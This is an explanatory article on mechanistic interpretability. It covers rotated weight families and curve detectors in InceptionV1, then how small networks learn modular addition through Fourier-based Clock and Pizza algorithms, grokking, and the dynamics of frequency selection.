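Rotated copies need matching weights. Consider ten early detectors at steps of 36° that feed ten later detectors at the same angles. There are 100 connections. If rotating the image by one step is to move the activations along by one place in both layers, the weight from early detector $k$ to later detector $j$ must equal the weight from $k+1$ to $j+1$. The weight then depends only on the difference:

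$$W_{jk}=w(j-k),$$

where the difference wraps around at 10. Ten numbers fill the whole table. If the family is also symmetric under mirroring, a difference of +36° has the same weight as −36°, and six numbers are enough. Olah and colleagues write the general rule as $W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$, where $T$ is the transformation that turns one copy into another.

In a convolutional network, each of these weights is a small grid, because the later detector receives input from several positions, and this grid has to rotate too. A square grid fits onto itself after a quarter turn but not after a 36° turn, so for most angles the rule can hold only approximately.

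The clearest example in InceptionV1 connects four early curve detectors, 90° apart, to four later ones. Each later detector has positive weights from the early detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation, and the grids of weights rotate with the detectors. Olah and colleagues chose these four for their even spacing and clean weights, so this is a best case. Colour circuits follow a similar rule based on difference in hue instead of angle. Detectors for the same hue excite each other, those for slightly different hues inhibit each other, and those for very different hues have weights near zero.

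The same approach explains how a network can add or remove sensitivity to orientation. The detectors in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* get their orientations from one pattern of weights that appears at several angles. A circle detector removes this sensitivity by taking positive input from curve detectors of every orientation, each at its own place around the circle. Its output, like the sum in the table of line detectors, hardly changes when the image rotates.

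Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, reports a similar sum for features of different sizes. ResNet18 is a small image classifier in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. A channel is one detector applied at every position. In some channels, the input responds to a small version of a feature and the block's output responds to a larger version, so their sum responds to both. Longon tested each channel with artificial images designed to activate it. To pass, a channel had to respond more strongly in the block's output when the input's image was enlarged, and the sum's responses to the small and large versions had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other. 46 channels passed in one block and 23 in another, about 18% in both cases.

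Longon then replaced the activity of these channels with its average. Compared with doing the same to random channels, this harmed accuracy more on enlarged photographs than on ordinary ones. The effect was small, but it appeared at all five magnifications. This is some evidence that the network uses the sums, although the channels were identified using only artificial images.

Olah and colleagues built the rule for rotation into a model loosely based on InceptionV1, requiring half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor, since they made no effort to tune it, but it developed what looked by eye like counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur. Because the design didn't determine which features would be copied, the experiment suggests that these are natural ones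 for an image classifier to repeat at many angles.

### The ten curve detectors

The best-studied family is a set of ten neurons in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b. Each one responds to curves that bulge in a particular direction, and together they cover the full 360°. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the curves have a radius of around 60 pixels. If we rotate a photograph that activates one detector, that detector's activation gradually falls and the next detector starts to fire.

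The detectors are more selective for orientation than for radius. A drawn curve with a suitable orientation and radius can raise a detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and the detector also responds to a wide range of similar radii. Tight curves activate it over a wider range of orientations because they turn through more angles in the same space. A straight edge, which is a curve with an infinite radius, produces only a weak response over a narrow range of orientations.

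The weights largely explain this behaviour. Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, and these feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, which together feed the ten neurons in mixed3b. Let $a_\varphi(p)$ be the activation of the line detector for angle $\varphi$ at position $p$. Leaving out the early curve detectors, we can write the curve detector for angle $\theta$ as

$$c_\theta=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_p\sum_\varphi w\big(\varphi-\theta,\ R_{-\theta}\,p\big)\,a_\varphi(p)\Big),$$

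where $R_{-\theta}$ turns the position back by $\theta$. The function $w$ is a template for one curve detector, and changing $\theta$ turns the template to give the others.

The template is positive where a line would be tangent to the curve. On a curve with a radius of 60 pixels, the tangent 16 pixels from the middle has turned by 15°, but the curve has moved only 2 pixels away from a straight line. A straight edge therefore matches part of the template and produces a weak response.

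The early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that bulge the opposite way. This second response is gone in mixed3b, probably because of the negative weights between opposite orientations.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building a curve detector from it. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. The network has about 50,000 weights, far too many to choose one at a time. But because most of the circuit consists of rotated copies, a person has to understand only about one-fiftieth as much.

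Cammarata and colleagues drew synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations and compared the responses of the artificial neurons with those of the learned ones. They report that the artificial neurons approximate the learned ones across the range. This is good evidence that they have the main algorithm right, since a mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce similar tuning to both radius and orientation.

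Drawn curves are an easy test, though. The learned detectors respond to curves in photographs with very different colours, textures and lighting, but the hand-built circuit does not handle this variety well. It reproduces the geometry of curve detection but leaves out much of what makes the detectors work on natural images.

### What the rotation rule leaves out

The rule describes how the detectors relate to one another, but not what any of them detects. For example, InceptionV1's detectors for parted fur satisfy the same equation as its curve detectors. Similarly, Olah argues in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that when we reverse engineer a network, we can understand the weights only if we already understand the neurons they connect.

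A researcher sorted over 800 photographs by hand to find out what made one curve detector fire. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. Much of the rest came from images that the researcher had not labelled as curves but that turned out to contain faint ones. The word "curve" therefore describes this neuron's strong responses well, but it is a less certain description of the weak ones.

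The symmetry between the members is also imperfect. Tiny changes in a drawn curve can shift an activation by several standard deviations, which would not happen with a smooth template. Olah and colleagues note that one member of a family may have slightly different wiring or an exception, so someone who studies only one member and relies on the rule for the others could miss it. The ten preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones.

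The gaps result from looking at single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's activations and found additional curve detectors, each spread over several neurons, that respond to some of the missing orientations. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into three detectors: one for each orientation and a leftover one for both. Increasing the penalty on the number of active features weakened the leftover detector and strengthened the other two.

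Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey, but they make it hard to say how many curve detectors the layer has. Ten of its neurons detect curves, but the number of curve features an autoencoder finds depends on the autoencoder's settings.

### From separate detectors to a continuous curve

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the layer represents curve orientation as a single feature that varies continuously. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose dictionary consists of small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. A block can represent a feature as it varies. One 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves of every orientation, so it covered the whole family.

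As a drawn curve turns through 360°, the block's output $m(\theta)$ traces a closed loop in activation space. Fel and colleagues split the loop into waves:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(u_\omega\cos\omega\theta+v_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big),$$

where $m_0$, $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are fixed lists of numbers. The wave with $\omega=1$ goes round once per turn and accounts for 59% of the variance. The next two waves account for 18% and 12%, and all the others share the remaining 11%.

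The additional waves make nearby orientations easier to distinguish. Suppose each wave traces a circle, the circles lie in planes at right angles to one another, and a detector's weights match the loop at $\theta=0$. Its response is then proportional to $0.59\cos\theta+0.18\cos2\theta+0.12\cos3\theta$. At 36° the response is 56% of its maximum, and at 72° it is below zero, so the detector does not fire. With the first wave alone, the response would be 81% at 36° and 31% at 72°.

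Fel and colleagues propose that the second wave also explains why some families of curve-detecting neurons repeat after half a turn. Adding 180° to $\theta$ adds 360° to $2\theta$, which leaves $\cos2\theta$ and $\sin2\theta$ unchanged. A neuron that uses only this wave therefore responds equally to curves that bulge in opposite directions.

It is less clear how much the loop adds to the earlier description. Ten neurons with bell-shaped responses around a circle would also trace a closed loop, and its Fourier transform would also contain several waves, with sizes that depend on the width of the bells, so the wave sizes fit either account. The continuous description does cover orientations between those of the ten neurons, where the rule about reordering activations doesn't apply because there is no copy of the detector. One could decide between the two accounts by applying the halfway test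 from the weekday example in the first section to points on this loop.

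## How does a small network do modular addition with sines and cosines?

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number, called the modulus, as hours on a clock do at 12. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and researchers understand some of them well enough to write their calculation as a formula.

### A late jump to correct answers

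In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of a table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97, then tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. In one run on division, the network got nearly all of its training questions right within 1,000 steps. On unseen questions it stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle, but they did not work out what the circle was for.

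Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a smaller network, a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Its input is two number tokens and an equals sign. Four attention heads copy information from the numbers to the equals sign, 512 neurons process the result, and the output weights turn the neurons' activations into 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It soon memorized its training pairs but did poorly on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

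### The algorithm

For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. To add $a$ and $b$, the network does the following:

1. The embedding places both numbers on a circle, $a$ at the angle $A = w_k a$ and $b$ at the angle $B = w_k b$, and stores the cosine and sine of each angle.

2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points into one, using the angle-addition identities:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
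$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

3. The output weights compare this point with every candidate answer $c$, which has the angle $C = w_k c$:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these scores over several frequencies.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ or differs from it by a multiple of 113, because adding 113 moves the point around the circle a whole number of times. The network therefore needs no separate step for sums of 113 or more. Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. It is also known as the Clock algorithm because it adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face.

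Step 3 is easy for a network. The values $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed for each answer, so the output weights can store them. Step 2 is harder because it needs products of a number that depends on $a$ and a number that depends on $b$, while most of a network only computes weighted sums. Attention heads can supply such products, since a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can vary with the input. In this network, the share of attention that each head pays to $a$ is close to

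$$\tfrac12 + f(a) - f(b), \qquad f(n) = r\cos(w_k n + \delta),$$

where $f$ is a wave with a single frequency for each head, and $r$ and $\delta$ are its size and phase. This formula accounts for 98% to 99% of the variance. Two of the heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, multiply this wave by copied information of the same frequency. The other two have opposite attention patterns at frequency 42, so their variations cancel, and they seem only to make the embedding's waves larger. Products at the remaining frequencies must therefore come mainly from the neurons.

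### 5 + 4 modulo 7, by hand

A modulus of 7 is small enough to check without a computer. At frequency 1, each step turns the point by 51.4°. The number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975, and the number 4 has cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434. The identities give

$$\cos: \quad (-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) = 0.200 - 0.423 = -0.223$$
$$\sin: \quad (-0.975)(-0.901) + (-0.223)(-0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975$$

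which is the point for 2. Comparing it with the candidate 2 gives $0.223^2 + 0.975^2 = 1$. The candidate 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, so its score is 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.62.

There are only three frequencies to choose from, because 4, 5 and 6 give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1. The scores for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are as follows.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1 and 2 together | All three |
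|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. If we use the scores as logits, the correct answer gets a probability of 31% with one frequency, 59% with two and 85% with all three. All the waves peak at the correct answer, but each has its second-highest score at a different pair of wrong answers, so adding the waves increases the gap between the correct answer and the rest.

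If the network uses every distinct nonzero frequency, each wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, whatever the prime modulus $p$. A wrong answer's scores at frequencies 0 to $p-1$ are the horizontal coordinates of evenly spaced points on a circle, so they add up to zero. Frequency 0 contributes 1, so the others add up to −1. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give equal scores, so counting only one from each pair gives −0.5.

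A network needs several frequencies much more at modulus 113. With a single wave, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. For frequency 14, these are the answers 8 steps from the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn. The wave with frequency 35 gives those same answers −0.990, so adding it removes the near-tie. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the closest competitor, 16 steps away, scores 2.59. To give the correct answer a probability of 99%, a network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,400 with one wave, but by only about 3 with these five. This difference matters in a network with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

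### Four lines of evidence

Either the algorithm or a stored table of sums would explain the network's answers, so Nanda and colleagues checked each part of the algorithm against the network's weights and activations.

The Fourier transform of the embedding has 56 possible frequencies, but only six are large, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The Fourier transform of the logits is also sparse. Only 20 of its more than 12,000 components are significant, all at the same five frequencies. A lookup table that raised only the logit of the correct answer would not give a sparse transform, because a single spike contains every frequency in equal amounts.

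The second check concerned the weights that connect the neurons to the logits. These weights form a 113 by 512 grid that is almost exactly a combination of ten patterns, the cosine and sine of $c$ at each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the grid, so the output in effect depends on ten weighted sums of the 512 neurons. Under the algorithm, these sums should be proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, and these functions explain 93% to 98% of their variance. For example, in the sum for the cosine at frequency 14, the product of the two cosines has a coefficient of 44.6 and the product of the two sines has a coefficient of −43.6. The first identity requires equal sizes and opposite signs, so the match is close but not exact. The logits themselves should be a weighted sum of five waves in $a+b-c$, and a fit of this form with only five adjustable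 numbers explains 95% of the variance in over a million logits.

Nanda and colleagues then fitted each neuron with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which can include products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explains over 85% of the variance. The output weights of these neurons match their frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons at frequency 14 affect the logits almost only through waves of frequency 14.

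Finally, they altered the network and measured its loss, which is 0 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and 4.73 when it gives all 113 possible answers equal probability.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |
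| Replace the logits with the five-wave formula | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does no harm. The idealized formula does better than the network it describes, so the 5% of the variance it omits is more likely to be noise than part of a second method. The improvement has no practical value, though, since the original network already gives the correct answer a probability above 99.9999%.

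This result supports the strongest of the four claims on the first section's scale, a stated algorithm backed by interventions at several stages. However, 79 neurons fall short of the 85% mark, and similar networks can compute $a+b$ from the same circles using the Pizza algorithm, which a later section compares with this one. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the algorithm described here, with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

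### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for them earlier in training. They measured the network's loss with only those five frequencies left in the logits, and its loss on the training pairs with the five removed. From these two losses, they identified three phases of training.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training answers, and removing the five frequencies made little difference to them. From 1,400 to 9,400 epochs, the circuit formed. The training answers relied more and more on the five waves, and the weights shrank overall, although the ordinary loss barely moved on either training or unseen pairs. Between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, weight decay removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the waves on unseen pairs, and accuracy on those pairs jumped. The jump came at the end of a gradual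 process, most of which didn't show up in the accuracy.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the start of training differently. In their network, which adds modulo 23, the waves grow from the beginning, but each neuron contains a mixture of them that fits only the training data. The network first learned pairs it had seen in both orders, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on pairs it had seen in only one order fell to zero before it memorized those too. Both accounts may be right, since the networks differ in design, modulus and the share of pairs used for training (75% here).

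Results also differ on whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other restraint on the weights, but Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found grokking in a two-layer network with no such restraint. Weight decay and similar methods made it happen sooner and with less data.

Grokking can occur without waves or arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data easily, but it does well on new data only after its weights reach a narrower range of sizes, which takes time.

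### Weights that follow a formula

Taking a trained network apart shows what it learned, but not why training led to waves. It helps to know first how simple a network of this kind can be. Gromov wrote down weights for a two-layer network that adds modulo any number $p$, without training it. Each neuron has one frequency, with $w = 2\pi k/p$, and squares its input:

$$h(a,b)=\big(\cos(wa+\varphi_1)+\cos(wb+\varphi_2)\big)^2.$$

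Its output weight for the answer $c$ is $\cos(wc+\varphi_3)$. Squaring is what makes the neuron multiply, because $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$. Here the product becomes

$$2\cos(wa+\varphi_1)\cos(wb+\varphi_2)=\cos(w(a+b)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2)+\cos(w(a-b)+\varphi_1-\varphi_2).$$

Multiplying the first term by the output weight yields, among other things,

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(w(a+b-c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\big).$$

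Gromov chooses the phases so that $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$, and can otherwise pick them at random. The term above then has no leftover phase, so it peaks at the correct answer in every neuron. The other terms, such as waves in $a-b$ and $2a$, have leftover phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they largely cancel when the network has many neurons.

Gromov trained networks on addition modulo 97, and they learned nearly the same weights as the formula. The weights were periodic, and $\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3$ clustered tightly around zero. The trained networks were more accurate than the formula at the same width, since training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random phases do.

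Most networks use neurons that replace negative values with zero instead of squaring, but He and colleagues found that this makes little difference. They swapped the neurons' function in a trained network of this kind, without retraining it. The network still got every sum right with absolute values, squares or fourth powers. With the plain input or its cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for a modulus of 23. The functions that work all have a part that has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, and this part supplies the products.

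### Why one frequency per neuron?

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain the waves as the most efficient use of limited weights. The margin on a question is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any question, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Earlier theory showed that the best solutions approach the largest possible margin as the penalty on large weights shrinks toward zero.

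Morwani and colleagues proved what such a solution looks like for a two-layer network that squares its inputs, trains on all the pairs and has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. Every neuron has a single frequency, its phases obey Gromov's condition, and every possible frequency occurs in the network.

The reason for a single frequency is fairly simple. Let $\hat u(j)$, $\hat v(j)$ and $\hat w(j)$ be the Fourier components of a neuron's weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the answer. Its average contribution to the margin is proportional to

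$$\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$

Only matching frequencies contribute, because products of waves with different frequencies average to zero over all pairs. A neuron's contribution at each frequency depends on the product of three amplitudes, while the limit on its weights depends on their squares, so it is more efficient for a neuron to specialize in one frequency. If a neuron with all its weight on one frequency contributes 1, then splitting the weight equally between two frequencies reduces each amplitude to $1/\sqrt2$ of what it was, and the total contribution falls to $2\times(1/\sqrt2)^3=0.71$.

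The theorem uses an unusual measure of total weight, chosen to suit the squaring neurons. In a more ordinary network that added modulo 71, the strongest frequency held around 90% of the power in a typical neuron, not the 100% the theorem predicts. The discrepancy is bigger for the number of frequencies. The theorem predicts that a network will use every frequency, or 56 at modulus 113, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. The explanation for single-frequency neurons still seems to apply to that transformer.

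### A race between frequencies

A maximum margin describes where training should end up, but not how it gets there. He et al. tracked training in two-layer networks with 512 neurons that learned all the sums modulo 23. Each neuron started with small random amounts of all 11 frequencies and ended with a single frequency.

For each frequency in a neuron, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be its size in the input and output weights, and let $D$ be how far the phases are from Gromov's condition. (Here $a$ and $b$ share their input weights, so the output phase should be twice the input phase.) In a version of the network with squaring neurons, while the weights are still small, the sizes change at the rates

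$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

and $D$ moves toward zero. Each frequency grows independently of the others, and its growth speeds up as it gets larger and its phases align. Small advantages therefore become large ones. If two frequencies have perfectly aligned phases and one starts 10% larger, then by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold the other has grown only tenfold. He and colleagues compare the starting values to lottery tickets, since chance decides which frequency wins in each neuron.

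They also worked out that a full set of such neurons, with all frequencies and evenly spread phases, gives the correct answer the highest logit but produces smaller false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the logits are proportional to 2.5 for the correct answer 2, 0.75 for 3 and 1 (2 × 5 and 2 × 4 modulo 7), and −1 for the other four. The false peaks do no harm if the weights are large enough, because turning logits into probabilities magnifies the differences.

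The argument about shifts in the first section implies that the frequencies are independent. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for modular addition, the data statistics that drive early training amount to shifts around a circle. Since shifts don't mix waves, each wave grows approximately on its own. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a generalized form of modular addition, where each neuron settles on a single combination of frequencies.

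This outcome is typical of networks with many neurons, but Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a neuron trained alone can end up with no dominant frequency. In one construction, the neuron responds to just one pair of numbers, and training pushes its input down until it never fires again. Its weights then freeze with equal power at every frequency. In another, the neuron stays active but memorizes a single entry of the table. Both outcomes have a positive probability when the starting weights are random. One neuron can't learn the whole table, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence from full networks, but any general theory needs further conditions to account for it.

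The number of frequencies a network relies on also depends partly on how it was trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes networks that learned addition modulo 31 under a modified learning rule. They still depended on their strongest frequencies, but spread this dependence over more frequencies than ordinarily trained networks did.

### Adding letters, and networks built for circles

In all these networks the numbers are separate symbols. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the task to a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The letters A to W stand for 0 to 22, so given handwritten pictures of F and E (5 and 4), the model has to draw a J (9).

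When each letter had one fixed picture, the model grokked and used the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Its attention weights and the information it copied contained sine and cosine waves that each depended on one input number, and the next layer contained products of these waves. The angle-addition identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance in weighted sums of that layer's activations. This is close to what Nanda and colleagues found, although this model has no logits for its answers.

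Kim and colleagues then used 256 different pictures of each letter. The same design failed to learn until they added a layer before the attention heads, which sorted the varied pictures into clusters by letter. The new model drew the correct letter for 94% of unseen pairs. To find out when it did the arithmetic, they replaced the unfinished picture with a noisy version of a wrong letter at different points in the 50 steps. Early on, the model could still change the wrong letter to the correct one. From step 20 on, it never did and only cleaned up the wrong letter. The circle in its activations broke down at about the same time. Across several moduli and two sets of handwriting, the step at which the waves broke down predicted the step at which corrections stopped, with a squared correlation of 0.84. This timing links the waves to the arithmetic, though the experiment altered the picture and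 not the waves themselves.

If the solution lies on circles, a network biased toward circles should learn it sooner. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested this at modulus 113 by fixing the lengths of the output weights and of the residual stream, so that only the stream's direction could carry information. Ordinary transformers took 54,160 epochs on average to grok. The constrained ones took about 2,400, and their accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together, with no memorization phase. They used the same kind of circuit, since keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved over 99% of their accuracy. Placing waves in the embedding before training shortened it by only a few hundred more epochs.

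In a separate test, Yildirim made the attention heads give every token equal weight. The heads then can't compute products, so the neurons have to compute all of them. An otherwise ordinary transformer still learned the task in all ten runs, again without the delay.

Multiplication modulo a prime also has a circular solution, because every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$. Their product is $3^9$, which equals $3^3$, or 6, because the powers repeat every six steps. The constant-length network learned multiplication modulo 113 about 13 times as fast as the ordinary networks.

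For contrast, Yildirim trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, the order in which two are combined matters, and the known solutions do not reduce to points on circles. Eight of ten ordinary networks learned this task within 100,000 epochs. In every run, the constant-length networks memorized their training pairs perfectly but stayed near chance on the other pairs.

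## Can one network have several correct mathematical descriptions?

The Clock algorithm of the previous section adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. Circular embeddings also allow another method, so finding them doesn't prove that a network uses the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention heads, while others had heads fixed to give every token equal attention, which left those heads unable to multiply. The two networks they studied most closely, one of each kind, both added perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

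### Adding numbers by their midpoint

A head with fixed attention can only average the two embeddings. The average of two points on a circle is the point halfway between them, and the identities for adding two cosines or two sines give its position:

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb\big)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

As before, $w=2\pi k/p$ for frequency $k$ and modulus $p$. The bracket on the right is a direction that depends only on $a+b$. The factor in front depends only on $a-b$ and determines how far the midpoint is from the centre.

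On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies toward 2 o'clock, 87% of the way to the rim. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction, halfway to the rim. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies halfway toward 8 o'clock, which is on the same line through the centre. All three pairs sum to 4 modulo 12. Every sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by identifying the midpoint's line. The regions around the lines look like narrow slices, and Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza algorithm.

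Since opposite directions stand for the same sum, the network has to discard the sign of the midpoint. Absolute values do this. If $t=w(a+b)/2$, then

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t=\cos(w(a+b)),$$

with an error of at most 0.17, and a similar expression gives $\sin(w(a+b))$. Ordinary neurons can compute absolute values in pairs, because $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The rest is the same as in the Clock, and the logit for the answer $c$ is approximately

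$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Clock's logit is the cosine on the right without the factor in front. This factor makes the Pizza less reliable when the two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite on the circle. On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the three sums, 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite the factor is below 0.03, so a little noise can change the answer.

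The network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%. The embeddings also contained three fainter circles with twice the frequencies of the main ones. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so points that are opposite on a main circle coincide on its fainter counterpart. The three fainter circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, but keeping all six circles restored perfect accuracy.

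### How to tell a Pizza from a Clock

Both algorithms give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues looked for other ways to tell them apart. One uses gradients, which measure how much a logit would change if each number in an embedding changed slightly. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the gradients for $a$ and $b$ are identical. In the Clock formula, the gradients point at the angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so their similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

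Zhong and colleagues measured an average similarity of 99% in the network with fixed attention, which fits the Pizza almost exactly. The network with ordinary attention averaged 33%, which is too low for a pure Pizza but well above the zero that the Clock formula implies.

They also checked whether the logit of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. On a scale where 0 means that it depends only on this difference and 1 means that the difference is irrelevant, the network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other network scored 0.85. Finally, they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. The Clock formula still fits fairly well because the two formulas share a cosine, so a good fit to one is weak evidence until someone has tried the other.

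Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with heads partway between fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the measurements switched quite sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like values, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks near the switch may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings by their criterion, and the figure was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

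### Midpoints in networks with ordinary attention

Later work found that the two networks are more alike than these measurements suggest. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at the neurons' inputs, before the step that replaces negative values with zero. In the first layer of every design they trained, the input to a typical neuron was close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, with the same frequency. If the two waves also have the same phase $\varphi$, their sum is

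$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)=2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right).$$

This is twice the midpoint's coordinate along one direction, so a layer of such neurons takes the midpoint as its input. That is consistent with the finding of Nanda and colleagues that products of waves describe the neurons well, because they fitted the neurons' outputs, and replacing negative values with zero creates products that are absent from the inputs.

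Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, tested whether the phases are equal. They took a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and plotted the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency. Under the Clock algorithm, the points should lie on a circle, because the angles have already been added. In both networks, the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. The researchers also trained 703 networks of each of several designs and recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated each neuron most. With both fixed and ordinary attention, the strongest pairs clustered near $a=b$, as expected if the phases are equal.

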